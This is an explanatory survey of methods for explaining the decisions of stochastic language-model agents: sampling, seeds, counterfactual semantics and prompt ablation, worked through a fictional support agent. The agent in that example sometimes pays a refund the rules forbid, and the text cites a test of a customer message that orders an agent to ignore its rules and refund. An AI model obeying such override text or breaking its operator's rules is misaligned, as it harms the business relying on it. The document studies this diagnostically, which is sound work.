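# Explaining the decisions of stochastic AI agents: methods and computational costs

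## Why does the same AI agent act differently from one run to the next?

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by repeatedly observing its situation, choosing an action, and seeing the result. Agents can answer customers, repair software, drive simulated cars, or play games. Many are stochastic, meaning that their behavior depends partly on chance, so the same agent can meet the same situation twice and act differently. This makes their decisions hard to explain, because a log records only one run, and an explanation drawn from it may not hold for the next. Researchers therefore explain such agents largely by experiment. They change something, run the agent again, often many times, and compare the results. Each run takes computing time and costs money.

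Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. A run is one execution of the agent on a task, from start to end. An outcome function scores a finished run, for example 1 if a repaired program works and 0 if it does not.

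Older explanation methods are designed to identify which features of the input, such as pixels or words, influenced a single prediction. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining an agent means explaining its whole sequence of states, actions and observations, because success or failure depends on that sequence rather than any single output.

### Once round the loop

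Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that continues text. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that uses a language model as its reasoning engine and adds memory, tools and a way of acting on its surroundings.

A fictional online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. A customer sends a message, or ticket, asking for a refund on a pair of headphones. The shop refunds purchases up to 30 days old, and this one is 47 days old, so no refund is due. The agent can look up an order, issue a refund, ask the customer a question, or pass the case to a human employee.

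Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, describe the cycle with five quantities. The state S holds everything available to the agent at that moment: the goal, the conversation so far, the refund rules it has retrieved, its list of tools, and the condition of the outside world, such as the order database and the clock. Software around the model turns part of this into one long text, the context, and passes it to the model. The model returns an output Y, which is more text. The software parses that text into an action A, here a call to the order database. The database returns an observation O, the date of purchase. The software then adds the output, the action and the observation to the state, and the cycle starts again from the new state S′:

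S → Y → A → O → S′

The run ends when the model's output is a final reply and not another tool call.

### From a token to a tool call

A language model writes its output one token at a time. A token is a fragment of text, on average about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each position the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the probabilities favour the top scores. For token i with score z, the probability is

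$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal work through a vocabulary of four tokens. Three of them are enough to see the effect, with the simplification that each tool name counts as one token (in practice it would take several):

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| escalate_case | 1.35 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
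| ask_clarify | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

To draw a token, the software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains it. Suppose the number is 0.80. At temperature 1, lookup_order covers the range from 0 to 0.65, so the agent hands the case to a human instead. At temperature 0.5, lookup_order extends to 0.87, so the same number leads the agent to look up the order. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. At a setting of 0, software normally just picks the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

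A different token often changes only the phrasing in a conversation, but it can make an agent call a different tool. The agent then gets a different observation, which changes the context for the rest of the run. The chance of at least one such departure also grows with the length of the run. If the top token had a 99% chance at each of 200 positions, only about 13 runs in 100 would take the top token every time.

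The policy of a language-model agent is a distribution over actions, not tokens. Many different texts parse into the same action, and the probability of the action is the sum of the probabilities of those texts. Two runs can therefore have almost no sentences in common and still take all the same actions. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) treat the language model as a stochastic policy whose "situation" is the full history of actions and observations so far. Two runs that continue from the same history are then two samples from the same distribution over possible futures.

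Reinforcement learning agents can act randomly without generating text. A driving policy, for example, may brake with probability 0.7 and change lanes with probability 0.3. Even if the policy always brakes, runs can differ because the environment is also random, and the simulated driver behind may or may not react in time.

### What a fixed seed controls

The random numbers in a computer usually come from a deterministic procedure, and its starting value, the seed, fixes the whole series. Sampling can therefore be repeated by reusing the seed. If two copies of a model have the same context and compute the same probabilities, the same random number selects the same token. Both copies append that token, so their contexts still match, and the same argument applies to every later token. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with two copies of GPT-2, a small older model.

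The argument holds only if nothing but the random draw changes between runs, and in a working agent much else changes too. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish the layers at which variation enters, and the shop provides an example of each.

| Layer | What might change for the headphone ticket | Does a fixed seed control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The draw lands on escalate_case | Yes, given the same model, context and probabilities |
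| Serving hardware and batching | Rounding reverses two nearly equal scores | No |
| Assembly of the context | A search retrieves a different passage of the refund rules | No; this takes a saved context |
| Parsing and control software | A time-out sets off a second attempt | No; this takes control of software versions and timing |
| Tools and the outside world | The customer gives a different answer | No; this takes recorded or simulated responses |

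Hardware can also make runs differ. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) explains how this affects users. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, so how busy the server is can change the scores for one customer's request. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued towards "Queens, New York" and 8 towards "New York City". With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were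 identical. These routines were slower in a separate test with a smaller model, where a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of them.

OpenAI and Google Cloud both describe a fixed seed as a "best effort" and do not guarantee identical answers. Microsoft adds that answers can vary even when the seed and the reported server configuration both match, and that longer outputs are generally less repeatable, which is a problem for agents because they write at length. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may give different outputs at temperature 0. Some newer models do not let users control the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores any temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

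Setting the temperature to 0 also changes the agent's policy, which would be a problem even if the setting worked perfectly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that one coding agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Explaining the agent's behaviour at temperature 0 therefore doesn't explain its behaviour at temperature 1, the setting its makers recommend. Freezing the remaining layers avoids this problem but requires rebuilding a saved state exactly, which often fails.

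### How much runs differ in practice

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this variation directly. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tasks involved things such as email, calendars and stock lists. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so any difference between runs had to come from the model's side.

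Yagubyan scored agreement between runs in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Tool-sequence similarity counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's ordered list of tools into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. For example, a run that looks up, asks and refunds scores 0.67 against a run that looks up and refunds. Argument consistency is the share of values in the tool calls, such as dates, search terms and recipients, that two runs have in common. The average was 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments, so agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied more in the arguments. The 0.69 exaggerates the variation in arguments alone, because a step where two runs call different tools also scores 0 for arguments. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings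 tomorrow", and 0.72 for the rest.

Only variation in tool choice was associated with failure. Runs succeeded 90.2% of the time when tool agreement was high and 61.2% when it was low. Argument consistency had no detectable relation to success, but this may not hold for agents that handle money, because the amount of a refund is an argument.

Runs also diverged early, with 60% of first differences appearing within the first two steps. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, which left little room to diverge late. Longer runs give better evidence of when divergence begins. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on 500 software-repair tasks, using three models, two sets of control software and two temperatures, with ten repetitions of each combination. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For the model DeepSWE-preview, lowering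 the temperature from 1 to 0 delayed divergence but did not prevent it, moving the median from token 5 to token 56.

One of their cases concerns a repair to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Two runs of the same model at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file, later put the new code in the wrong place, and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues interpret this as a small difference cascading into opposite outcomes. They may be right, but two logs are not enough to show that "search" makes failure more likely than "check", because the runs also differed in many later tokens. Testing this would require restarting from token 94 many times with each wording.

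Other measurements show much less variation between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, success rates over three complete repetitions had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. But an average over many tasks can stay stable even when results on individual tasks vary. In one of the set-ups tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview had an average score of 34.4%, which varied by only about 1.5 points between repetitions. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it solved the other 37.4% in some attempts and failed them in others.

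*ContractBench* (2026) reports results closer to the level of a single task. Across 25 models, 86.6% of model-task pairs received the same score in all three runs, and the disagreements were concentrated in timing-sensitive tasks. However, an agent can get the same score through different actions, and three runs can miss an occasional mistake. An agent that makes a certain mistake in 10% of its runs will still produce three matching results 73% of the time.

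### Explaining one run and explaining a tendency

Suppose the shop runs its agent 100 times on the headphone ticket, and in 40 runs the agent pays the refund that the rules forbid. The ticket includes the sentence "Your colleague on the phone told me this would be no problem." The shop deletes only that sentence and runs the agent another 100 times. This time the agent pays the refund in 10 runs. The shop and these figures are fictional, and 100 real runs would give only rough estimates of such rates.

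The outcome function here returns 1 if the agent paid the undue refund and 0 otherwise. Deleting the sentence is an intervention, a deliberate change made to observe its effect. The effect is the change in the probability that the agent pays the refund, which falls by 30 percentage points, from 0.40 to 0.10.

That comparison shows that the sentence about the colleague accounts for most of the agent's tendency to refund on this ticket. Something else in the ticket, the instructions or the model must account for the 10 refunds that remain. The tendency is a property of the policy in a given situation, and an engineer deciding whether to rewrite the agent's instructions wants to know what causes it.

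An auditor reviewing a single payment instead needs to know why run 17 ended in a refund. The sentence in the ticket cannot explain why run 17 ended in a refund and run 18 did not, because both runs started from the same ticket. The auditor might find in the logs that a random draw at the second step of run 17 led the agent to issue the refund before looking up the purchase date. The fall from 40 to 10 across the two hundred results also does not establish whether run 17 would have ended in a refund without the sentence, because the agent sometimes issues refunds without it.

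## What does "it would have acted otherwise" mean when the agent acts partly by chance?

Saying that something caused an agent's action usually means that without it the agent would have acted otherwise. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would or might have happened had something been different. For a deterministic program, one test is enough to check such a statement. A language model at temperature 0, with everything else held fixed, gives each prompt exactly one output, so anyone can find out how it would have answered a different prompt by entering that prompt. Beckers notes in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that everyone agrees about this case.

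The test fails for a stochastic agent. Suppose the auditor deletes the sentence about the colleague from run 17's ticket, reruns the shop's agent once, and sees no refund. This is weak evidence that the sentence made a difference, because a rerun with the sentence in place would also have had a 60% chance of ending without a refund.

More runs would estimate the agent's tendency more precisely (0.40 with the sentence and 0.10 without it), but they couldn't show whether run 17 would have ended differently with a different ticket. That depends on whether the agent would have made new random draws or kept the same ones. Researchers have worked out both readings in detail, and they give different answers.

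### Drawing afresh

Beckers defends the first reading. Had the ticket been different, the agent would have drawn its tokens anew, so the things it might have done are simply the things it does on the altered ticket, with the same probabilities. Write x and y for the actual input and output, and mark the counterfactual ones with an asterisk:

$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid X = x,\ Y = y,\ X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*)$$

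The left side is the probability that the output would have been y\*, given everything that actually happened. The right side is the ordinary probability of y\* on the altered input. The actual output y appears only on the left, so it does not affect the answer. Beckers calls this the simple semantics. Under this reading, if the sentence had been missing, run 17 and every other run on that ticket would each have ended in a refund with probability 0.10.

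The formula follows from a nondeterministic causal model, which consists of variables, arrows from causes (the "parents") to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its parents' values. No hidden cause determines which value comes up. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) adds a rule for counterfactuals, under which a variable keeps its actual value if all its parents keep theirs, and otherwise the ordinary probabilities apply. Each token of a language model depends on the whole text before it, so changing the prompt changes a parent of every later token, and each is drawn from its ordinary probabilities regardless of what the actual run produced.

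A database's answer, however, depends on the query rather than the whole conversation, so if the agent sends the same query in the altered run, the rule keeps the recorded answer. Beckers makes a similar point about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. In these processes, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the simple semantics does not hold in general.

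### Keeping the draws

The second reading holds the luck fixed. It comes from the structural causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each variable is a fixed function of its parents and a noise term:

$$X_i = f_i(\text{parents}_i,\ U_i)$$

All the chance is in the noise terms U, so once they have values, everything else is determined. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, apply Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning to language models. Association concerns what goes with what, intervention concerns what happens after a change, and counterfactuality concerns what would have happened in a particular past case. Running the edited ticket 100 times answers a question of intervention, but the auditor's question is counterfactual. On Pearl's account, answering it takes three steps: inferring the noise from what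 happened, making the change, and computing the outcome with the inferred noise in place.

The computation needs a function that turns noise into a choice among several actions. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed the one that most later work uses. For each option j, draw a number u between 0 and 1 and compute g = −log(−log u), which has what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. Then pick the option with the highest total:

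$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_j\ (\log p_j + g_j)$$

Because g is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, option j wins with probability exactly p, so this method samples as well as any other. It also gives each option its own random value, g, separate from its probability, so we can compute a counterfactual by changing the probabilities and keeping the same values of g.

Researchers can either record the random draws while the model generates a text or infer them afterwards. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, build the formula into the model's sampler and save the state of the random number generator at every token, so that the software can produce the same numbers again. This works only for runs prepared in advance. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text. At each position, the token in the text must have had the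 highest total of score and noise, so their algorithm draws a plausible value for that total, draws lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtracts the model's scores to leave the noise. This gives one set of draws that could have produced the text, and repeating the procedure gives others. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which the makers of most commercial models do not offer.

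Chatzi and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 write a short story about a Captain Lyra, who hunts for a golden island and ends up alone and full of regret. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue from there. The new story diverged from the original after a few words when the model made new random draws, but when it reused the original draws, the text stayed the same into the third sentence. It then moved towards a happy ending in which Maeve's lost love returns. Because the draws were the same, the name change must have caused the difference. In a larger test with 2,000 prompts and two models, they found that reusing the draws consistently produced texts closer to the originals than making new ones.

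The second reading is good at detecting side effects because it keeps the original random draws, so the text changes only if a change to the model alters some of the probabilities. Two continuations sampled with fresh draws differ even when the change did nothing. Keeping the draws can also reduce the number of runs that a comparison needs. Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to check an edit that was supposed to teach GPT2-XL, an older model, that the Louvre is in Rome without changing anything else. They took the openings of random Wikipedia sentences, which had no reason to involve the Louvre, and compared the original model's continuations with their counterfactuals under the edited model. The two differed by roughly 10 to 15% in edit distance, and this editing technique was the most precise of those they tried.

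### One choice, worked both ways

Suppose an agent chose action A when A had probability 0.6 and action B had probability 0.4. On an altered input, these probabilities would have been swapped. Would the agent have chosen B?

With a fresh draw, the answer is yes with probability 0.6.

If the random draws are kept, A's win on the original input means that log 0.6 + g(A) was greater than log 0.4 + g(B), so g(B) − g(A) was less than log 1.5, or about 0.405. On the altered input, B wins if g(B) − g(A) is greater than −0.405. The agent therefore switches from A to B only when g(B) − g(A) is between −0.405 and 0.405. This happens in 20% of all draws, and A wins on the original input in 60%, so the probability of a switch given that A won is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3.

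The same arithmetic is easier to see with 100 runs, of which 60 chose A and 40 chose B.

| Reading | Of the 60 runs that chose A, how many would choose B? | Of the 40 runs that chose B, how many would choose B again? | Total choosing B on the altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Draws kept | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Both readings give a total of 60, which is also the result of running the altered input many times. They differ only in which runs would have switched, so no experiment with new runs can show which reading is correct.

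In the second row, no run moves against the trend. B became more likely, so every run that had chosen B sticks with it. Oberst and Sontag call the general principle counterfactual stability. Suppose the agent chose option i, and the altered input multiplies i's probability by at least as much as it multiplies j's. Then the agent would not have chosen j instead. Formally, if

$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

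then the probability of j in the counterfactual is 0. In the example, B's probability grew by a factor of 1.5 while A's shrank by a third, so runs that chose B cannot switch to A. With only two options this settles everything, because the other 20 B's have to come from the runs that chose A.

Stability is an assumption that no data can test. Without it, a structural model could have all 60 A runs switch to B and all 40 B runs switch to A, and still match the totals. The probability that a run which chose A would have switched can therefore be anything from 1/3 to 1.

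A range can still be useful. If the auditor treats the whole run as one choice between paying and not paying, 40 runs in 100 pay with the sentence about the colleague and only 10 in 100 pay without it, so at most 10 of the 40 paying runs could have paid anyway. If the auditor knows only that run 17 was one of those 40, the probability that it would have paid without the sentence is at most 10/40, or 0.25, in any structural model. With fresh draws, it is 0.10. The probability that run 17 would not have paid without the sentence is therefore at least 0.75, if the measured rates are accurate. Details from the log of run 17 could change that figure, because the 40 runs may not all be alike.

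### Three or more actions

With more options, even the second reading no longer gives a unique answer. A token is ordinarily drawn by laying the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and choosing the option whose segment contains a random number. The order of the segments doesn't affect any option's probability, but Oberst and Sontag show that it can decide a counterfactual. Their example has four options with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, which an intervention changes to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Option 2 came up, so the random number was between 0.25 and 0.50. After the intervention, that range belongs to option 3 if the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but to option 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. So one sampler makes option 3 certain and the other makes option 4 certain, though nobody could tell the two apart by watching what they choose.

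Stability rules out option 3 here, because its probability fell while option 2's stayed the same. But stability does not usually leave a single answer. Suppose, using figures from Beckers, that on a certain ticket the shop's agent asks a question with probability 0.3, pays a refund with probability 0.4, and escalates to a human with probability 0.3. A new instruction forbids refunds, and the probabilities become 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability does not determine what a run that paid a refund would have done under the new instruction.

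Out of 100 runs, the 30 that escalated would still escalate under stability, because escalation gained the most. Of the other 70, 40 must ask a question and 30 must escalate, but stability does not determine which runs do which. If all 30 runs that asked a question still ask one, only 10 of the 40 refund runs switch to asking a question. If all 30 switch to escalating, all 40 refund runs switch to asking a question. The probability that a refund run would have asked a question can therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. The Gumbel-max formula gives 0.35, and a fresh draw gives 0.40.

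Beckers objects that the step from 0.40 to 0.35 comes from one formula and that nothing in the actual run justifies it. Ravfogel and colleagues concede that other formulas are possible, but defend theirs as simple and similar to models long used in research on how people make decisions. These are fair reasons to use the formula by default, but they don't justify reporting 0.35 as a finding in an audit.

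A more cautious approach is to report the whole range of answers that compatible models give. According to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), this range, when computed exactly, is often too wide to be informative, sometimes running from 0 to 1, and the looseness compounds over successive steps. The paper adds two assumptions to narrow it. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also accounts for uncertainty in the probabilities themselves, which in practice are estimated from limited data. Even when the Gumbel-max formula is assumed, the paper's answers are therefore ranges, which the experiments estimate from 10,000 noise samples per transition.

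### Which luck should stay the same?

The choice between the readings matters most to people searching for explanations. A common kind of explanation is a small input change that would have led to a clearly different output. Keeping the draws pulls the counterfactual output towards the actual one, which Beckers argues makes such changes needlessly hard to find. In the two-option example, someone looking for a change that would more likely than not have led to B would accept the altered input on the first reading, where B has probability 0.6, but reject it on the second, where B has probability 1/3.

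Drawing afresh has the opposite fault, because it can make an irrelevant input seem to matter. Beckers considers a model that picks one of 1,000 answers with equal probability, whatever the input. With stability in force, a different input would certainly have produced the same answer, but with a fresh draw it would have produced a different one 99.9% of the time. In the same way, deleting a comma that has no effect on the shop's agent "would have" prevented the refund in run 17 with probability 0.6, though nobody would accept the comma as an explanation. Anyone who uses fresh draws therefore also has to rerun the unaltered input and count only the difference between the two sets of runs.

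Beckers suggests that people who want stability can have it without the Gumbel formula by excluding the outcomes that stability forbids and drawing afresh from the rest. In the two-option example, 36 of the 60 runs that chose A would then switch to B, as with any fresh draw, and all 40 that chose B would stay. So 76 of the 100 runs would choose B on an input where B's probability is 0.6. The individual answers no longer add up to the measured tendency, which is a serious drawback of avoiding the arbitrary formula this way.

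The technical dispute reflects an older one about whether chance is real. Pearl's models treat chance as ignorance of the causes that determine the outcome. The statistician Philip Dawid rejects the assumption that such causes always exist. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid on this point, but agrees with Pearl that a general theory of counterfactuals is still possible.

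A seed fixes a computer's "random" numbers, which seems to support the determinist. Beckers replies with the example of a sampler that takes its seed from the clock. On the determinist's view, the model's answer to a different prompt would then depend on whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday, which is not what anyone asking for an explanation has in mind. This reply is convincing for the random draws inside a language model, which don't represent anything else.

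It is less convincing for chance in the agent's surroundings, where what looks like luck often comes from facts that nobody recorded. If the customer was in a hurry that evening, she would have been in a hurry whatever the agent wrote. Oberst and Sontag were considering this kind of case when they asked whether a patient who died would have lived under different treatment. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a treatment policy on records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. The standard estimates rated the new policy above the one that had treated the patients, though it was actually worse. The counterfactual estimate made the same mistake because it relied on the same faulty model of the disease. But it also paired each patient's real history with an imagined one, which picked out the 10% who had died and would supposedly have lived. Although these answers were wrong,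 they identified cases that a doctor should look at. One patient's history showed the new policy stopping treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) applies the approach to a language-model agent that acts on the outside world. An operator tells the agent in plain words how to set up a 5G base station. The agent configures it, measures speeds and delays, and writes a report. The operator then wants to know what would have happened with a different request. The method replays the agent's own random draws, which the software has saved. It has no record of the network's random conditions, such as where the users were, so a neural network infers them from the measurements with the help of a simplified simulator. The comparison method reran the full system on the new request with fresh randomness. Over 100 test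 cases, the average error for speed was 0.15 with the inferred conditions and 0.28 with the rerun, and for delay it was 0.35 and 0.52. GPT-4, acting as judge, found the first method's report closer to the true counterfactual in 92 cases and the rerun's report closer in 8.

The study defined the "true" counterfactual as a rerun of the full system with the new request and the same random seed. That definition assumes the second reading, so the figures are not evidence for it. They do show that software can recover a good part of the random factors from measurements, even with a simulator cruder than the system itself. This is useful to a network operator because the users' locations were facts about the situation being explained.

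Because the inferred luck is still a guess, Farzaneh and colleagues also produce sets of possible reports instead of just one. The software keeps adding reports that are plausible and not too similar to those already in the set, and stops when one scores well enough. They tune the thresholds on 150 cases with known answers, so they can guarantee, with high confidence, that the set will lack an adequate report no more often than a rate the user chooses.

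### Comparing actions by meaning

Reusing a language model's random draws token by token causes a further problem for agents, because the same token can mean different things in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure. The agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to confront the animal. A method that reuses each token's random draw makes "2" more likely in the jungle, and so predicts recklessness from an agent that has just been careful. If the jungle offers a fourth option, the method has no draw to reuse for it, because the original scene had no fourth option.

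Their remedy puts a description of the action's meaning, such as "cautious" or "brave", between the situation and the action. The method first infers the noise behind the meaning of the actual action, ignoring the token. It then applies that noise to the new situation, which gives a probability for each meaning there. Finally, it turns meanings back into actions, favouring those the agent would ordinarily be likely to take. Given that the agent hid from the bear, it becomes more likely to choose either of the two cautious options in the jungle. Pona and colleagues also prove that the individual answers average out to the ordinary probabilities, which they require of any well-defined method. The procedure needs only samples of the model's output, so it can work with commercial models, though taking enough samples is expensive.

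In one test, GPT2-XL wrote short biographies before and after a change to its internal workings that made the biographies' subjects female. The profession should have stayed the same, but it changed in 40% of cases with the token method and 4% with the new one. In a test with emotions in Reddit comments, the same model's rates were 32% and 2%. These gaps are large, but the new method is designed to preserve whichever meaning its user selects, and the tests measured only whether it did so. They do not establish that a model that wrote about a male surgeon "would have" written about a female one.

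Someone also has to choose which meanings to distinguish. For the shop, the categories could be "pays" and "does not pay", or "checks the rules first" and "acts on the customer's word". A run that paid without checking and a run that paid after misreading the date belong to the same category under the first scheme but to different categories under the second. The two schemes can therefore give different counterfactuals for the same run.

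### What the listener already believes

A correct counterfactual can still be useless as an explanation. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanations and argue that a good one must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact it contains. Others test whether an explanation helps with prediction, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does with altered prompts. The listener's prior beliefs matter there too, because an explanation cannot improve a prediction that was already right.

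Suppose the auditor assumes that the shop's agent always looks up the purchase date before it pays. It would be news to her that the agent paid first in run 17, and that a different draw at the second step might have led it to check. The engineer would learn nothing from this, because he has seen the agent skip the check many times. But he believes that the agent ignores what customers claim about phone calls with colleagues, so he needs to know how much less often the agent pays when that claim is removed from the ticket.

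## Which part of the instructions, or which tool, changed the agent's behaviour?

The shop measured the effect of the customer's claim by deleting it and comparing refund rates. The same method works for any part of the input, such as a rule in the instructions, a retrieved passage or a tool. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for example, tests the effect of a line in a customer's message that orders the agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund.

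A few runs are rarely enough to show which part of a prompt changed an agent's behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) divided each prompt into three components, removed one at a time, and sampled five answers to each version. It counted a component as the most influential if removing it changed the answer most often. One prompt asked how many hours two people would need to finish a jigsaw puzzle, and the model answered 1 all five times. Without the puzzle's size and the people's speeds, it answered 1 four times and 2 once. This difference may be due to chance. If the model had a 10% chance of answering 2 to either version and otherwise answered 1, exactly this pattern would appear in about 19% of such comparisons.

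*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a way to separate an edit's effect from this background variation. The test collects equal numbers of outputs from the original prompt and the edited one. It then compares how similar in meaning the original outputs are to each other with how similar they are to the edited prompt's outputs. If the edit had no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the test repeatedly shuffles all the outputs into two random groups, makes the same comparison, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. The shuffling needs no further calls to the model.

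The shop can shuffle its results in the same way, using refunds instead of similarity. Suppose it had run the agent only 10 times with the sentence and 10 times without it, and the agent had given 4 refunds with the sentence and 1 without. If the shop splits those 20 runs at random into two groups of 10, the first group has at least 3 more refunds than the second 15% of the time. With 40 refunds in 100 runs against 10 in 100, a gap at least as large in the same direction appears less than once in 100,000 random splits.

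Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can avoid sampling new runs. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a method that deletes a sentence from the agent's context and measures how much the probability of the recorded action changes. This takes much less compute than sampling new runs, but it covers only the recorded action, and does not show what the agent would have done instead or how the run would have ended.

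### Searching for the words that matter

These comparisons require someone to suspect a particular sentence. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) automates the search. The method uses a classifier to grade many outputs from the same prompt, for example as toxic or not toxic, and combines the grades into one score, such as their average. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of words or sentences that, when masked, moves the score across a chosen threshold. Masking only part of the set must not be enough to do this.

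For example, they ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2 and graded the mood of each story. Most stories were negative, but some were positive. Removing the word "horrible" raised the average mood above zero. For a user who wants a positive average, that word therefore explains why the original prompt didn't produce one.

GPT-2 still wrote quite a few gloomy dog stories without it. A user who wanted very negative stories to be rare would get a different explanation for the same prompt, or none at all. The shop also has to choose a threshold. If it asks what keeps the refund rate above 25%, the sentence about the colleague is a complete explanation, because the rate without it is 10%. If the shop tolerates undue refunds in only 1% of runs, deleting the sentence is not enough and the search must continue. The search may find nothing, which would suggest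 that the cause lies in the model rather than the prompt.

The software first scores the original prompt and stops if the score is already acceptable. Otherwise, it replaces each word in turn with underscores and scores each altered prompt. If masking a single word makes the score acceptable, the software reports that word as an explanation. It then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found.

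Goethals and colleagues sampled 10 outputs for each version of a prompt, or 100 when they studied toxicity, because most prompts rarely or never produced toxic output. The search stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds. They tested two open models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion.

| Behaviour | Parts masked | Explanations per prompt (LLaMA / OLMo) | Parts per explanation (LLaMA / OLMo) |
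|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news story | Words | 3.06 / 4.77 | 1.12 / 1.04 |
| Toxic continuation | Words | 5.00 / 4.43 | 1.08 / 1.15 |
| Negative story | Sentences | 2.47 / 2.40 | 2.16 / 2.22 |

Masking one word was usually enough to bring political slant or toxicity under the threshold, while negative stories typically required masking two sentences. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", LLaMA and OLMo each wrote right-leaning stories 8 times out of 10. Masking "RFK" reduced LLaMA's count to 3. Masking "Trump" reduced OLMo's count to 0, but even masking "to" reduced it to 1.

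Ten outputs are too few to tell whether masking a word changed how often the stories lean right. The published lists include words whose masking reduced the number of right-leaning stories to 5. If each story has an 80% chance of leaning right and masking a word has no effect, the number still falls to 5 or lower about 3% of the time. In a headline of ten such words, there is about a 28% chance that at least one will be listed by mistake. If the true rate is 60%, the chance is 37% for each word. Goethals and colleagues describe their explanations as correct, but their search has no significance test, so some of the listed words are probably there by chance.

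The evidence is better for patterns across many prompts. Goethals and colleagues picked 100 new headlines containing many of the 20 words most strongly associated with right-leaning output in the explanations. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% of the time for random ones. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, the rate fell to 31.4%.

The number of outputs needed grows quickly with the length of the prompt. With n parts and m outputs per version, the first phase takes (n + 1)m outputs, which is 2,100 for 20 words and 100 outputs per version. Testing every pair of words adds 19,000, and testing every group of three adds another 114,000. For an agent, each output is a whole run with all its tool calls.

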